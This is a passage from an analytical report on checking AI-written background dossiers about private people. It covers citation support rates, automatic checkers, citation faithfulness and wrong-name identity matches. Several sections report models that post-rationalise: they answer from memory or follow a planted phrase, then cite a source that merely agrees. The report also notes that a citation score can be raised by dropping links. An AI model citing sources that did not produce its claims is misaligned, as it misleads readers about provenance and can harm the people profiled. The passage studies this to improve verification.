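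Jeong then had a language model compare each claim with the title and abstract of the cited paper. It found no support in 15.9% of cases, partial support in 47% and full support in 37%. With a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, the share with no support was 10.6%. Jeong calls all citations with no support "wrong-paper" citations, so the figure combines wrong documents with right documents that lack the claim. An abstract can also omit something that the full paper contains, but a check of 149 full texts gave almost the same rate, 16.1%. In model answers that Jeong had meant as reference material, nearly all the citations were real, but about 74% of the cited papers didn't support the text.

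Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, come closest to separating wrong documents from unsupported claims. They had 14 models write cited reports on general research questions. For each sentence and its citation, they tested whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. They call the last test "factual accuracy", but a true sentence fails it if the cited page doesn't contain the facts. These are the results for seven of the models:

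| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For GPT-5.4, all but one of 2,159 link tests succeeded. About 6% of the cited pages were off topic, and another 46% were on topic but didn't support the sentence. For all seven models, on-topic pages that didn't support the sentence were more common than dead links and off-topic pages combined. This failure is also the hardest for an employer to catch, because the employer has to read the page to notice it.

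Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released models since, and we can't infer how well those cite from these scores or from progress on other tasks. Jeong also tested three other leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but evaluated only their answers to the questions and didn't audit their citations.

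Cited sources supported claims less often when models could search more. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of times two models could call a tool, such as a search engine, from 2 to 150. Support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while almost all the links still opened and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues think the models lose track of which fact came from which page. Part of the fall may come from how the researchers matched sentences with citations. They counted a citation at the end of a passage for all the uncited sentences before it, so longer stretches of text between citations would lower the score. Even so, a thorough investigation of a person takes many searches, and an employer can't assume that a dossier based on more research has better citations.

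In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues tested the public websites of AI search engines and research agents in August 2025. They used two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks the sources that each statement cites, and the other marks the sources that support it. Citation accuracy is the share of marks in the first grid that also appear in the second. In their worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are to sources that support the statement, so its accuracy is 57%.

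They report that accuracy for research agents ranged from 40% to 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5 research agent scored 79%, Perplexity's 58%, and GPT-5 with ordinary web search 31%. The second grid also shows support that the answer failed to cite. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that systems often cite an irrelevant source when another source in their list would have supported the statement. If the link cited for Weber's job doesn't support the claim, the employer should check the other sources before rejecting it.

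None of these studies tested dossiers on people. Chen and colleagues did, and their best result, 93%, is much higher than any support rate in the table. But they counted short facts and asked whether each was true and about the right person. Onweller and colleagues tested whole sentences, which can fail because of one detail, and accepted only the cited page as evidence. An employer who follows the links in a long narrative dossier is making a check more like Onweller and colleagues' test.

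### How automatic checkers judge support

Checking 300 claims by hand takes days, so vendors and researchers use programs. The simplest count the words that a claim and a passage share. Others convert both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measure how close the lists are. Both methods can miss small differences in wording that change what a claim means. "A colleague alleged that Weber approved the payments" and "Weber approved the payments" share most of their words and are about the same events, but the first reports only an allegation.

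Entailment models are designed to estimate whether one text, if true, makes another true. They learn this from pairs of texts that people have labelled. The most flexible method is an LLM judge, a general language model that receives the claim, the source and written instructions, and returns a verdict. Jeong, Onweller and colleagues, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues all used LLM judges for the results above, so the accuracy of those results depends on the accuracy of the judges.

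There is little evidence on how reliable the judges are. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared theirs with human labels on 100 examples and found a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderate. Onweller and colleagues adjusted theirs after reviewing 50 to 100 verdicts, but don't report a rate of agreement. In Jeong's study, the two models agreed well with each other, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.755. In a preliminary check by people who weren't medical experts, agreement was only 0.29 and 0.51, and they found fewer unsupported citations than the models did.

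Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein found the same pattern in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 examples. Their kappa was 0.83 with each other but about 0.47 with the human labels. The two models matched the human labels 93% and 88% of the time on short factual answers, but only 58% and 63% of the time on a set of expert-written questions. Two models can make the same mistakes, so a vendor that confirms one model's verdicts with another has weaker evidence than the agreement suggests.

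Ding and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a checker that works on one dataset also works on others. They tested eight cheaper checkers on four collections of human-labeled AI answers. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a checker gives a higher score to a randomly chosen supported claim than to a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect checker scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

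One entailment model came first on short answers, with an AUROC of 0.90. On a set of long answers it scored 0.53, barely better than chance, while a program that compares the meanings of words came first with 0.91. Answer length alone doesn't explain the drop, because the same entailment model came first on another set of long answers, with 0.80. The purpose-built checker MiniCheck had the most consistent scores, though it wasn't the best on every dataset. When the program with the best average on three of the datasets was used on the fourth, its AUROC was on average 0.17 below that of the best program for that dataset.

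As an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8 did better, scoring 0.73 to 0.92 across the four datasets. But it cost about 100 times as much as the cheaper programs and returned no usable score for 15% of the examples. None of the eight programs was reliably near the best, and they weren't tested on a dataset of dossiers. A company checking dossiers automatically should first have people label a sample of its own claims, then test the checkers on those.

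When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT to check facts, most of its mistakes were passing unsupported facts as supported. Another program was worse than ChatGPT on individual facts, but its wrong passes and false alarms largely cancelled out, so its overall score came within two percentage points of the human score for two of the three systems. That is good enough for ranking systems, but Weber needs the verdict on her own fine to be right. A checker for dossiers should lean towards flagging too much, since a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a missed error may lose the subject a job.

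### What checking citations leaves out

Huang and colleagues object that even a perfect citation check would miss claims that have no citation. It would also pass any claim found in the cited document, even if that document is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

A claim that needs a source and has none lowers citation recall. Citation precision and DeepTRACE's citation accuracy cover only the citations that exist, so an agent could raise its score on either by removing the links from its least supported sentences. Anyone buying a checker should ask how it handles sentences without links.

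Checking a claim against its cited source won't show whether the source is out of date. Suppose a newspaper correctly reported in 2018 that a regulator had fined Anna Weber, and a tribunal cancelled the fine a year later. The article still supports the claim that the regulator fined her, so the claim would pass every test in this section. A reader would find the tribunal's decision only by searching beyond the cited article.

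Huang and colleagues therefore built an agent that checks claims against the wider literature. It reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, summarises them, and goes back to each with detailed questions. If it still doesn't have enough evidence, it searches again. It then gives a verdict with reasons.

To test such an agent, the researchers needed claims with known answers, which were difficult to produce. They asked PhD-level specialists to check AI reports in their own fields, and mixed in claims whose status they already knew. One in five of these known claims was supported, and the rest each contained a planted error. Working alone, the specialists labelled only 60.8% of the known claims correctly. They must have mislabelled between about a quarter and a half of the planted errors, depending on how many supported claims they got right. When the specialists reviewed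 disputes between the existing label and an AI agent's evidence, their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds.

Scientific claims usually have a literature to check against, but a claim about a private person may rest on one document. A wider search for Weber would also return other people with her name, and perhaps copies of the same wrong article. It can't replace checking the citation, which shows the employer where the claim came from, but both are worth doing for a claim that could lose her the job.

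### Testing the finance-director claim

Another claim in Weber's dossier is that she was finance director of Norvik Ltd from 2016 to 2019. Suppose the citation leads to Norvik's page in the company register, which records her appointment as finance director in 2017 and her resignation in 2019.

Suppose a report says that Weber was a company's finance director from 2016 to 2019 and cites a register. The link opens, and the page is about the right company. The sentence makes three claims, that she held the post, that she started in 2016 and that she left in 2019. The register supports only the post and the year she left. The statement "According to the register, Weber became finance director in 2016" is therefore false, and the whole sentence fails. Its recall score is zero if it is counted as one claim, but 67% if it is counted as three. A program that counts shared words would probably rate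 it highly, because the name, company, post and final year all match.

The register may not show that the claim is false, though, because 2017 could be the year she joined the board after starting the job in 2016. A checker that returns only "supported" or "not supported" gives the same result for a page that contradicts a claim and a page about something slightly different. The employer needs to know which it is, because a false start date could look like a lie on her CV.

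Now suppose the agent adds the CV as a second citation. The CV gives 2016 to 2019, so it supports the whole sentence by itself. Recall rises from zero to 100%. Precision is 50% because only one of the two citations supports the claim. The sentence counts as fully supported, although the register still gives 2017. FActScore wouldn't help, because it assumes the sources don't conflict.

A better sentence would be: "Weber's CV gives 2016 as the year she became finance director of Norvik, and the company register gives 2017." Each half has a supporting source, and the employer can see the discrepancy and ask her about it.

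## Whether the cited source is where the claim came from

If the model took Anna Weber's job dates from her CV but cited a press release that gives the same dates, the citation would pass any check of whether the source supports the claim. Finding out where the dates came from therefore takes a different kind of test.

### Faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate support from origin. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical term for writing from retrieved text.) They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

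- The document was among those the model retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document causally affected the statement.

A citation that meets only the first two conditions is correct but unfaithful. In the paper's example, someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model has one document that gives Berlin as the capital and another about Berlin's nightlife. A model that learned the answer in training might cite the first document only because it agrees with that answer. The reader would see the same sentence and citation if the model had taken the answer from the document.

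Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They describe any citation a system adds after writing the text as unfaithful by design. But by their own definition, a citation added later can be faithful if it points to a page that shaped the sentence.

Researchers can test the causal condition in two ways. They can change the relevant fact in the cited document and see whether the answer changes, or add irrelevant text elsewhere and see whether the citation changes. Wallat and colleagues ran the second test.

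### The 57% figure

The researchers used Command R+, a large model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. It answered real users' questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a passage the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. The phrase alone isn't evidence, so if the model now cites that passage, it is probably just matching words.

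When the phrase was added to a random passage, the model cited that passage for 12% of the statements that reappeared in the new answer. The figure was 57% for passages that were relevant to the question but previously uncited, and 55% for passages it had already cited for something else.

The 57% is therefore how often a planted phrase misled one model in the worst of three conditions, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) nonetheless repeats it as a finding about "current attributed RAG systems".

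Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted phrase. When they planted the phrase in a relevant but uncited passage, the citation moved for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set that used ordinary web text. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary.

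The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited 79% to 90% of them again after the planting, but it cited all of them without any planting, so the high rate doesn't show that planting caused the citations. Some of the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found may also reflect passages that the model would have cited anyway.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The reward never depended on the citation, so when a vendor says its new agent answers more accurately, its citations may be no better.

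A more charitable reading of these results is that a model told to answer from the passages may be following its instructions, because the passage contains the claim's words once the phrase is in it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applies.

### Changing a fact and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where a claim came from. Their procedure has five steps:

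1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages and adds citations.
2. Software finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
3. The software replaces that number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers the same question from the edited passages.
5. If it gives the false number, it used the passages. If it gives the original number, it used its memory. The researchers discard most cases where it gives neither or both.

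After one such edit, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967, which is absurd but faithful to the passages. The same model was also asked when the Seljuk Empire began. It answered from memory with the true date, 1037, but cited two passages, even though the passages now gave 1866.

The table gives the share of claims that came from memory, excluding undecided cases. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values set during training.

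| Model | Date moved 2–5 years | Date moved 18–40 years (default) | Date moved 120–200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | not tested | 1.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not tested | 6.5% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-3B | not tested | 8.3% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 17.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not tested | 15.7% | not tested |

The four largest models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the claims they remembered, about the same as for claims from the passages. Readers therefore could not tell which claims came from memory by checking whether they had a citation.

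The rates depend heavily on how far the researchers moved the date. It is reasonable for a model to reject a date that is off by two centuries, so the test partly measures how strongly the model resists implausible evidence. The smallest change avoids most of this problem, so 4.6% and 8.5% are the more useful figures. Small details of the method also affect the rates. When Abbas and colleagues at first forgot to edit the titles, models could still read "2016 Summer Olympics" at the top of a passage, and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 18.7% instead of 8.2%.

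All six models are small and open, and far weaker than the strongest now in use. Larger models in the Qwen family answered from memory more often, but that trend can't be used to estimate the rate for a much larger model. The main results also cover only answers containing a number that the software could change, mostly dates, so they leave out claims such as "left under investigation". The test also creates a conflict between memory and source that is usually absent. When both give 2016, the model may draw on both, and the test shows only which one it follows when they disagree.

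### Detecting remembered claims

Rerunning every sentence of a dossier with altered sources would be slow, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a quicker way to spot remembered claims. They first tried support checkers, but the four entailment models they tested did about as well as chance, with an average AUROC of 0.53 (random guessing scores 0.5).

Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalisation itself, since a model that answers from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. That explains why support checking must fail in ordinary use, where even a perfect checker would pass such a citation. It doesn't fully explain their test result, because the edits had removed the true date from every passage, so a careful checker should have rejected the remembered answers. Instead, Qwen2.5-7B's remembered answers scored higher on average than its answers from the passages. The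 checkers seem to have missed the changed dates, which is a separate reason to distrust them on a claim like Weber's start date.

The best signal compared how uncertain the model was about the disputed number with and without the passages. If reading the passages barely changes its uncertainty, it probably knew the number already. This gave an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.88, depending on the model, but most of the claims it flagged were still false alarms. Flagging claims is worthwhile only if

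share of flags that are right > 1 / (1 + c),

where c is the cost of missing a remembered claim divided by the cost of a false alarm. If the two cost the same, more than half the flags must be right, and the best model reached 45%. For a dossier, a miss could easily cost five times as much as a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to 17%. At that ratio, flagging 35% of Qwen2.5-14B's claims cut the total cost by 46%. But that was the largest gain on any model, and the method needs the model's internal probabilities, which vendors of closed models generally don't reveal.

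A deeper problem is that the signal measures whether the model could produce a claim from memory, not whether it did. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the edited passages for 191 of them.

Another family of methods removes passages one at a time. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) calls this "leave-one-out" attribution and offers a faster way to estimate it. In its usual form, the influence of passage i on an answer is

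log P(answer | all passages) − log P(answer | all passages except i),

where P is the probability that the model would write that answer. A large drop in probability means that the answer depended on the passage. But if two articles both report Weber's fine, removing either one changes little, because the other remains. Both then score near zero, even though the claim came from them.

The model's memory has the same effect as a second article. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared four such methods on models before and after further training on some of the facts in the passages. The training changed which passages the methods ranked as most influential. The scores couldn't separate what came from the passages from what the model already knew, so a low score could mean that a passage was irrelevant or that the model already knew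 its contents. In Abbas and colleagues' test, removing single passages identified remembered claims only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.54 to 0.67).

### How models choose what to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B, to see what makes it add a citation. They gave it a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied the results of individual internal calculations from one run into the other and measured how much closer the model came to writing a citation mark.

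No single component controlled whether the model cited a source. Much depended on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected, which suggests that citing can happen alongside answering without depending on it. When they amplified the components involved in citing, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had missed, and its answers barely changed.

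If larger models work the same way, they could cite a page because it contains the words "Anna Weber", whether or not the claim came from it. But this result comes from one small model answering one-fact questions from one document, and van Dort and Heuss did not trace how it produced the answers.

Citations also leave out pages that could have supported the claim. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) found 113 pairs of pages that supported the same fact in searches by a GPT-5.4 agent. When they rewrote one page with headings and lists, it gained half a citation per answer on average, but the total number of citations didn't clearly change. When they reran a sample with identical input, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed. *What Gets Cited* (2026) found in 252,000 trials that formatting had little effect, while topic, price, recency and position mattered, so the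 effect of layout probably depends on the setting.

*Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that models cite English documents more accurately than equivalent ones in other languages. If Weber's career was mostly in Germany, the dossier could take its claims from German records but cite an English summary of them.

Commercial search engines show a similar gap between what a model cites and what it writes. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, studied answers to questions about products and services. In their reruns, every page that ChatGPT cited was one its own search had found. But in 46% of the cases where it mentioned a brand the user hadn't named, none of the cited pages named that brand either. Those names probably came from the model's memory.

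In systems with several agents, the model that writes the report may never see the original page. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open research systems in which some agents take notes for others. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 71% of the sampled sentences in the researcher agents' notes contained something the agents' input didn't support or had a missing or incomplete citation. A claim in the report can therefore come from a page whose citation was lost in the notes. Using raw excerpts in place of notes and telling the writing agent to avoid uncited material raised citation recall by about 5%.

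### Why faithfulness matters for a dossier

The case for caring about this has four premises:

1. Employers take a citation as a sign that the claim came from the evidence.
2. A model can get a claim elsewhere and then pick a source that agrees with it.
3. A source picked because it agrees is weaker evidence than one that led to the claim.
4. Employers can't tell the difference by reading the source.

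If all four hold, an employer who checks only for support will trust some claims too much.

The first premise, about readers' habits, seems reasonable because that is what a citation in a human investigator's report normally means, but the experiments above did not test it. The fourth premise follows from the definition, because a correct citation looks the same whether or not it is faithful.

There is good evidence for the second. Besides the memory tests, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that more than half of search agents' queries started from the models' own guesses rather than from anything they had retrieved. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the agents used it within the next three steps less than a third of the time.

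The third premise matters most. Suppose a claim about Weber is false, but any page mentioning an Anna Weber has a 5% chance of seeming to support it. A page chosen without regard to the claim would mislead the employer 5% of the time. If an agent searches 20 such pages for support, and the pages are independent, it will find at least one that seems to support the claim 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). In either case, the employer sees one page that seems to support the claim, and none of the others the agent may have checked.

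Searching to confirm a claim can also make the answer less accurate. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), planting a wrong hypothesis before the search began lowered accuracy by up to 43.5 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from agents deferring to the user who suggested the hypothesis, but an employer can cause the same problem by asking an agent to "confirm that Weber was fined". Opening more opposing evidence did not reliably improve the agents' answers, so telling them to look for it may not be enough.

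The model's memory of a claim and a page that matches it count as two pieces of evidence only if they are independent. They may not be, because the model may have learned the claim from that page or a copy of it.

A stronger objection is that readers need only a source that supports the claim. If a regulator's notice records the fine and identifies the right Anna Weber, it proves that the regulator fined her, even if the model's claim was a lucky guess. People also remember a fact and then look up a reference for it. The objection is right for claims that one authoritative record can settle, and the employer should spend the time reading that record.

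The objection is less convincing when the source is weak or the claim needs judgement. A single newspaper article might support "left under investigation", but its weight depends on whether the agent also found articles that contradict it. The objection also fails when the employer counts sources. The press release is a second source for Weber's dates only if the company didn't take them from her CV, and the agent may have picked the release just because its dates matched. Errors are also harder to correct. If the claim came from the CV, a vendor that removes a faulty press release may find the same claim in the next version of the dossier with a new citation.

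Faithfulness alone isn't enough either. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave models a note from a "verified source" that endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been right. Those models followed the source when relying on memory would have worked better. An employer should therefore first check whether the cited source supports the claim. If a damaging claim did come from a weak source, that is a reason to look further.

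### Private people

None of these experiments tested dossiers on private people, about whom a model should remember much less than about the Seljuk Empire. In Abbas and colleagues' test, 13.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims came from memory when it could produce the number without the passages, and 2.9% when it couldn't. On *LiveBrowseComp*'s questions about recent, obscure facts, every model answered fewer than 2% correctly without searching. Chen and Koudas found that little-known software vendors depended far more than big brands on a cited page that named them. These results suggest that a model will seldom recall a true fact about an ordinary tenant and then find a source for it. Politicians and heads of large companies are more like the subjects of these experiments.

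But a model can also take a claim from the CV, the employer's request or another agent's notes. It may use memorised facts about a better-known Anna Weber, or fill a gap with what is typical, such as an accounting qualification for a finance director. It can then search for a page that supports the claim. With a private person, there may be only one or two pages to compare and nobody in the office who would notice an error. A low rate of recall from memory therefore doesn't mean a low rate of post-rationalisation.

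A vendor could adapt the substitution test to find out. It would change 2016 to 2014 in a copy of the press release, leave the CV alone and have the agent write the sentence again. If the new dossier gives 2014, the date came from the release. If it still gives 2016, the date came from the CV or somewhere else, and the vendor can change the CV next. The vendor should repeat each run, since the output can vary even when the input doesn't. A log of the pages the agent opened can't replace this test, because the agent may open a page without using it.

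The agent might also report both dates. Qwen2.5-14B did something similar in about a quarter of its cases, giving the altered date and the one it had learned in training, with a note that the source looked wrong.

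## Whether the source is about the right person

Anna Weber's dossier says she was fined in 2018 and cites a regulator's notice. The notice could pass the tests for support and origin and still be about a different person with the same name, because those tests compare the claim with the cited document, and the name appears in both. To find out which Anna Weber the regulator fined, the employer needs another identifying detail, such as a birth date.

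### How one wrong match spreads

Even well-known people often share names. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* randomly sampled 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles on people with the same name, and found an average of 4.6 entries per name. Most people have no Wikipedia article, so the number of people sharing each name must be far higher.

*AmbigDocs* (2024), a test of language models on documents about different people or things with the same name, distinguishes an "ambiguous answer", which gives a fact about one of them without specifying which, from a "merged answer", which combines facts about several. A merged dossier would list Anna Weber's real career alongside a stranger's fine, and the employer would probably trust the fine more because the career was right. *AmbigDocs* also suggests that if one person is much more likely to be meant, an answer about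 that person can be more useful than no answer. That makes sense for a search engine, since most people who type in a name want the best-known person with that name, but an employer checking an ordinary applicant usually wants someone less well known.

The error grows because an agent uses what it finds to search further. The notice might mention a town and a former employer. If the agent accepts the notice, it adds both to the candidate's profile and searches for Anna Weber in that town. It may then find a court judgment, an old address and a bankrupt company, all connected to the same stranger. These details are consistent with one another, so the match looks better the longer the agent works. The agent may even discard the candidate's own records because they conflict with the profile. The Clearview tool that Lacsina described could go wrong in the same way, because everything it finds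 depends on one face match.

### How identity matching works

Identity matching compares details known about the subject, called identifiers, with those in a record. Identifiers include names, birth dates, addresses, photographs and national identity numbers. The most useful ones are stable, shared by few people and present in the record. Identity numbers are stable and distinctive, but news articles almost never print them. Addresses change, and many people change their surnames when they marry.

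A combination of a few ordinary details can identify a person. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier work by Sweeney showing that postcode, birth date and gender together could single out 87% of the US population. AI agents can also use clues that aren't standard fields on a form. The agent that Paleka and colleagues built worked out one volunteer's home address from the family's email domain, kw23.ch, which encoded the street (Kirchweg) and the house number. Such clues can link records that older software would not, but it is hard to estimate how often those links are wrong.

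Exact matching accepts a record only if the chosen identifiers are identical. It is fast and easy to explain, but it misses Anna Weber's record if a clerk typed her name as "Webber" or she has since changed it to Anna Weber-Lang. It can also accept records about the wrong people if it compares too few identifiers. A rule that compares only first and last names would accept the records of every Anna Weber in the country.

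Fuzzy matching allows for small differences and produces a score. One method counts the letter changes needed to turn one name into the other, and another compares how the names sound, so that "Meier" matches "Mayer". The software then combines the scores for the name, date and address. It can give more weight to rare details, since two records that share an unusual surname are more likely to be about the same person than two that share a common one.

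Language models can replace the scoring with a judgement. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes a system that searches for bad news about a bank's customer and has a model assess whether each article is about that customer. Older neural methods need training articles labelled with the right person, which are scarce in this field. A language model can rely on its general knowledge instead. That knowledge may help it tell a footballer from a politician with the same name, but it is unlikely to include much about an ordinary customer.

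Any system that scores possible matches needs a threshold above which it treats two records as belonging to one person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. If 1,000 people each had an account to find, the best system that Lermen and colleagues tested would link 680 correctly, miss 320, and make about 76 wrong links. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the 320 but also make more wrong links.

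The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the probability that a record is about the subject, including it does less expected harm than leaving it out when

p > F / (F + M),

where F is the cost of a false match and M is the cost of missing a true one. If the two cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If pinning a stranger's fine on a candidate is nine times as bad as missing a real one, it is 90%.

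Vendors and subjects will disagree about whether it is worse to miss a person's record or to attach someone else's. A client who later discovers a new employee's conviction will complain to the vendor, but a client who rejects a candidate over someone else's conviction may never learn of the mistake. The vendor therefore has a reason to set the threshold for a match too low. It could reduce the problem by setting two thresholds and having a person review every record that falls between them.

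### The chance that the fine is hers

Suppose 50 people, including the candidate, are called Anna Weber. If the notice gives only the name and is equally likely to be about any of them, the chance that the regulator fined the candidate is 2%.

Now suppose the notice also gives a birth year, which matches hers, and that any other Anna Weber has a 1 in 60 chance of matching it. The candidate is sure to match a record that is really hers. Among the other 49, an average of 49/60 would match by luck. The probability that the notice is about the candidate is therefore

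1 / (1 + 49/60) ≈ 55%.

A matching middle initial, with a 1 in 15 chance of agreeing by luck, raises it to

1 / (1 + 49/(60 × 15)) ≈ 95%.

Here, a record with a matching name and birth year is only slightly more likely than not to be about the right person, though most people would probably find the match convincing. Even at 95%, about five of every 100 candidates with matches this good would have a stranger's fine in their dossiers. A full birth date is much stronger evidence. If a namesake has a 1 in 21,900 chance of sharing it (60 years of 365 days), the name and date together give a 99.8% probability of a correct match, without the initial.

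These results depend on several assumptions:

- The notice is about one of the 50, and each is equally likely before anyone looks at the other details.
- The birth year and initial are correct, both in the notice and in what the employer knows about the candidate.
- The odds of 1 in 60 and 1 in 15 hold for people called Anna Weber, and not just for the population in general.
- The two details are independent, meaning that a namesake who shares the birth year is no more likely than any other to share the initial.

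The last two assumptions often fail because first and middle names go in and out of fashion. If many of the Anna Webers are about the same age, the chance of sharing a birth year might be 1 in 20, and a match on name and year would give only a 29% probability that the source is about the right person. If one in five Anna Webers born that year had a middle name beginning with M, a matching M would raise that probability to 67%, not 95%.

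The candidate may also be more likely than her namesakes to be the person fined, because she works in finance and a financial regulator is more likely to fine a finance worker than a nurse. If she were ten times as likely as each of the others, the name alone would give a 17% chance that the source is about her, and the matching birth year would raise that to 92%. But some of the other Anna Webers may also work in finance, and an employer who doesn't know how many can't tell how much weight to give her job.

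Fuzzy matching increases the number of people the notice could be about. Suppose the regulator's spelling is unreliable and, before checking other details, the notice is equally likely to be about any of 150 people called Anna Weber, Anne Weber or Anna Webber. If the year and initial match, the probability that it is about the right person is 86%.

A conflicting detail is stronger evidence than a matching one. Suppose 2% of notices give the wrong birth year. If the notice's year differs from the candidate's, the chance that it is about her falls from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 2,400. If the notice has no birth year, the chance stays at 1 in 50, so an agent that finds "no conflict" has no new reason to accept the match.

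The matching details also have to come from separate sources. If the agent copied the candidate's middle initial into her profile from the notice, the initials will match even if the notice is about someone else.

### Wrong matches in ordinary background checks

Companies attributed records to the wrong people long before they had language models. The credit bureau TransUnion sold a service that checked people's names against a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced in vLex's *Transunion LLC v. Ramirez*, the software compared only first and last names. If both matched, TransUnion added an alert to the person's credit report that the name was a "potential match". According to Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue* (2021), the problem became known in 2011 after one of the people flagged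 this way, Sergio Ramirez, went to a Nissan dealership.

The class in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* had 8,185 members with alerts in their files, and TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. According to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the court held 5–4 in June 2021 that only people whom the company had concretely harmed could seek damages in federal court. The decision overturned most of a $40 million judgment. The court was deciding who could sue, and it didn't endorse the matching.

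The alert was also literally true, because Ramirez's name matched one on the list. Anyone could have traced the claim to the Treasury. A checker that looked only for a supporting source would have passed it, but a car dealer wanted to know whether Ramirez himself was on the list.

Later in 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, published an advisory opinion on name-only matching. *Written Testimony of Ariel Nelson* (Nelson, 2022) quotes the Bureau's definition, which covers any match based solely on identical or similar first and last names. US law requires companies that supply consumer reports to follow reasonable procedures to make them as accurate as possible. The Bureau concluded that name-only matching does not meet this requirement, and neither does any other procedure that uses too few identifiers. An advisory opinion is only a regulator's reading of the law,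 and the regulator can withdraw it, but the duty itself is in the statute.

The Bureau also noted that using more identifiers is a relatively light burden. Nelson, a lawyer at the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, points out that the three big US credit bureaus already required a birth date or Social Security number before attaching a public record to anyone. She was testifying for a Maryland bill that would have led to similar standards for screening companies. For example, the bill would have allowed the combination of a full name, a full birth date and one further detail.

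Nelson cites figures from court cases against the screening company First Advantage, which prepared 3.5 million reports between 2010 and 2013. People disputed 17,431 of them, and the company revised 14,346. In 13,346 of the revised reports, the person had complained that a record belonged to someone else. That is about one in 260 of all the reports, but the true rate could be much higher because many people never see their report or don't know they can dispute it. Richard Williams, who sued the company, lost two jobs after it twice attributed another person's criminal record to him. By the time First Advantage corrected each report, the employer had hired someone else.

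In another case, people had disputed 3,726 entries over five years that listed them as sex offenders, and the company removed 3,594 of them. One man's report included his biological father's record. The court noted that the company could have avoided the mistake by comparing birth dates in the state's own files, but it had bought cheaper bulk data with fewer details. The company still won the case. A father and son may share a name and an address, so these two matches aren't independent, and a program that counts them separately will overestimate the chance that it has the right person.

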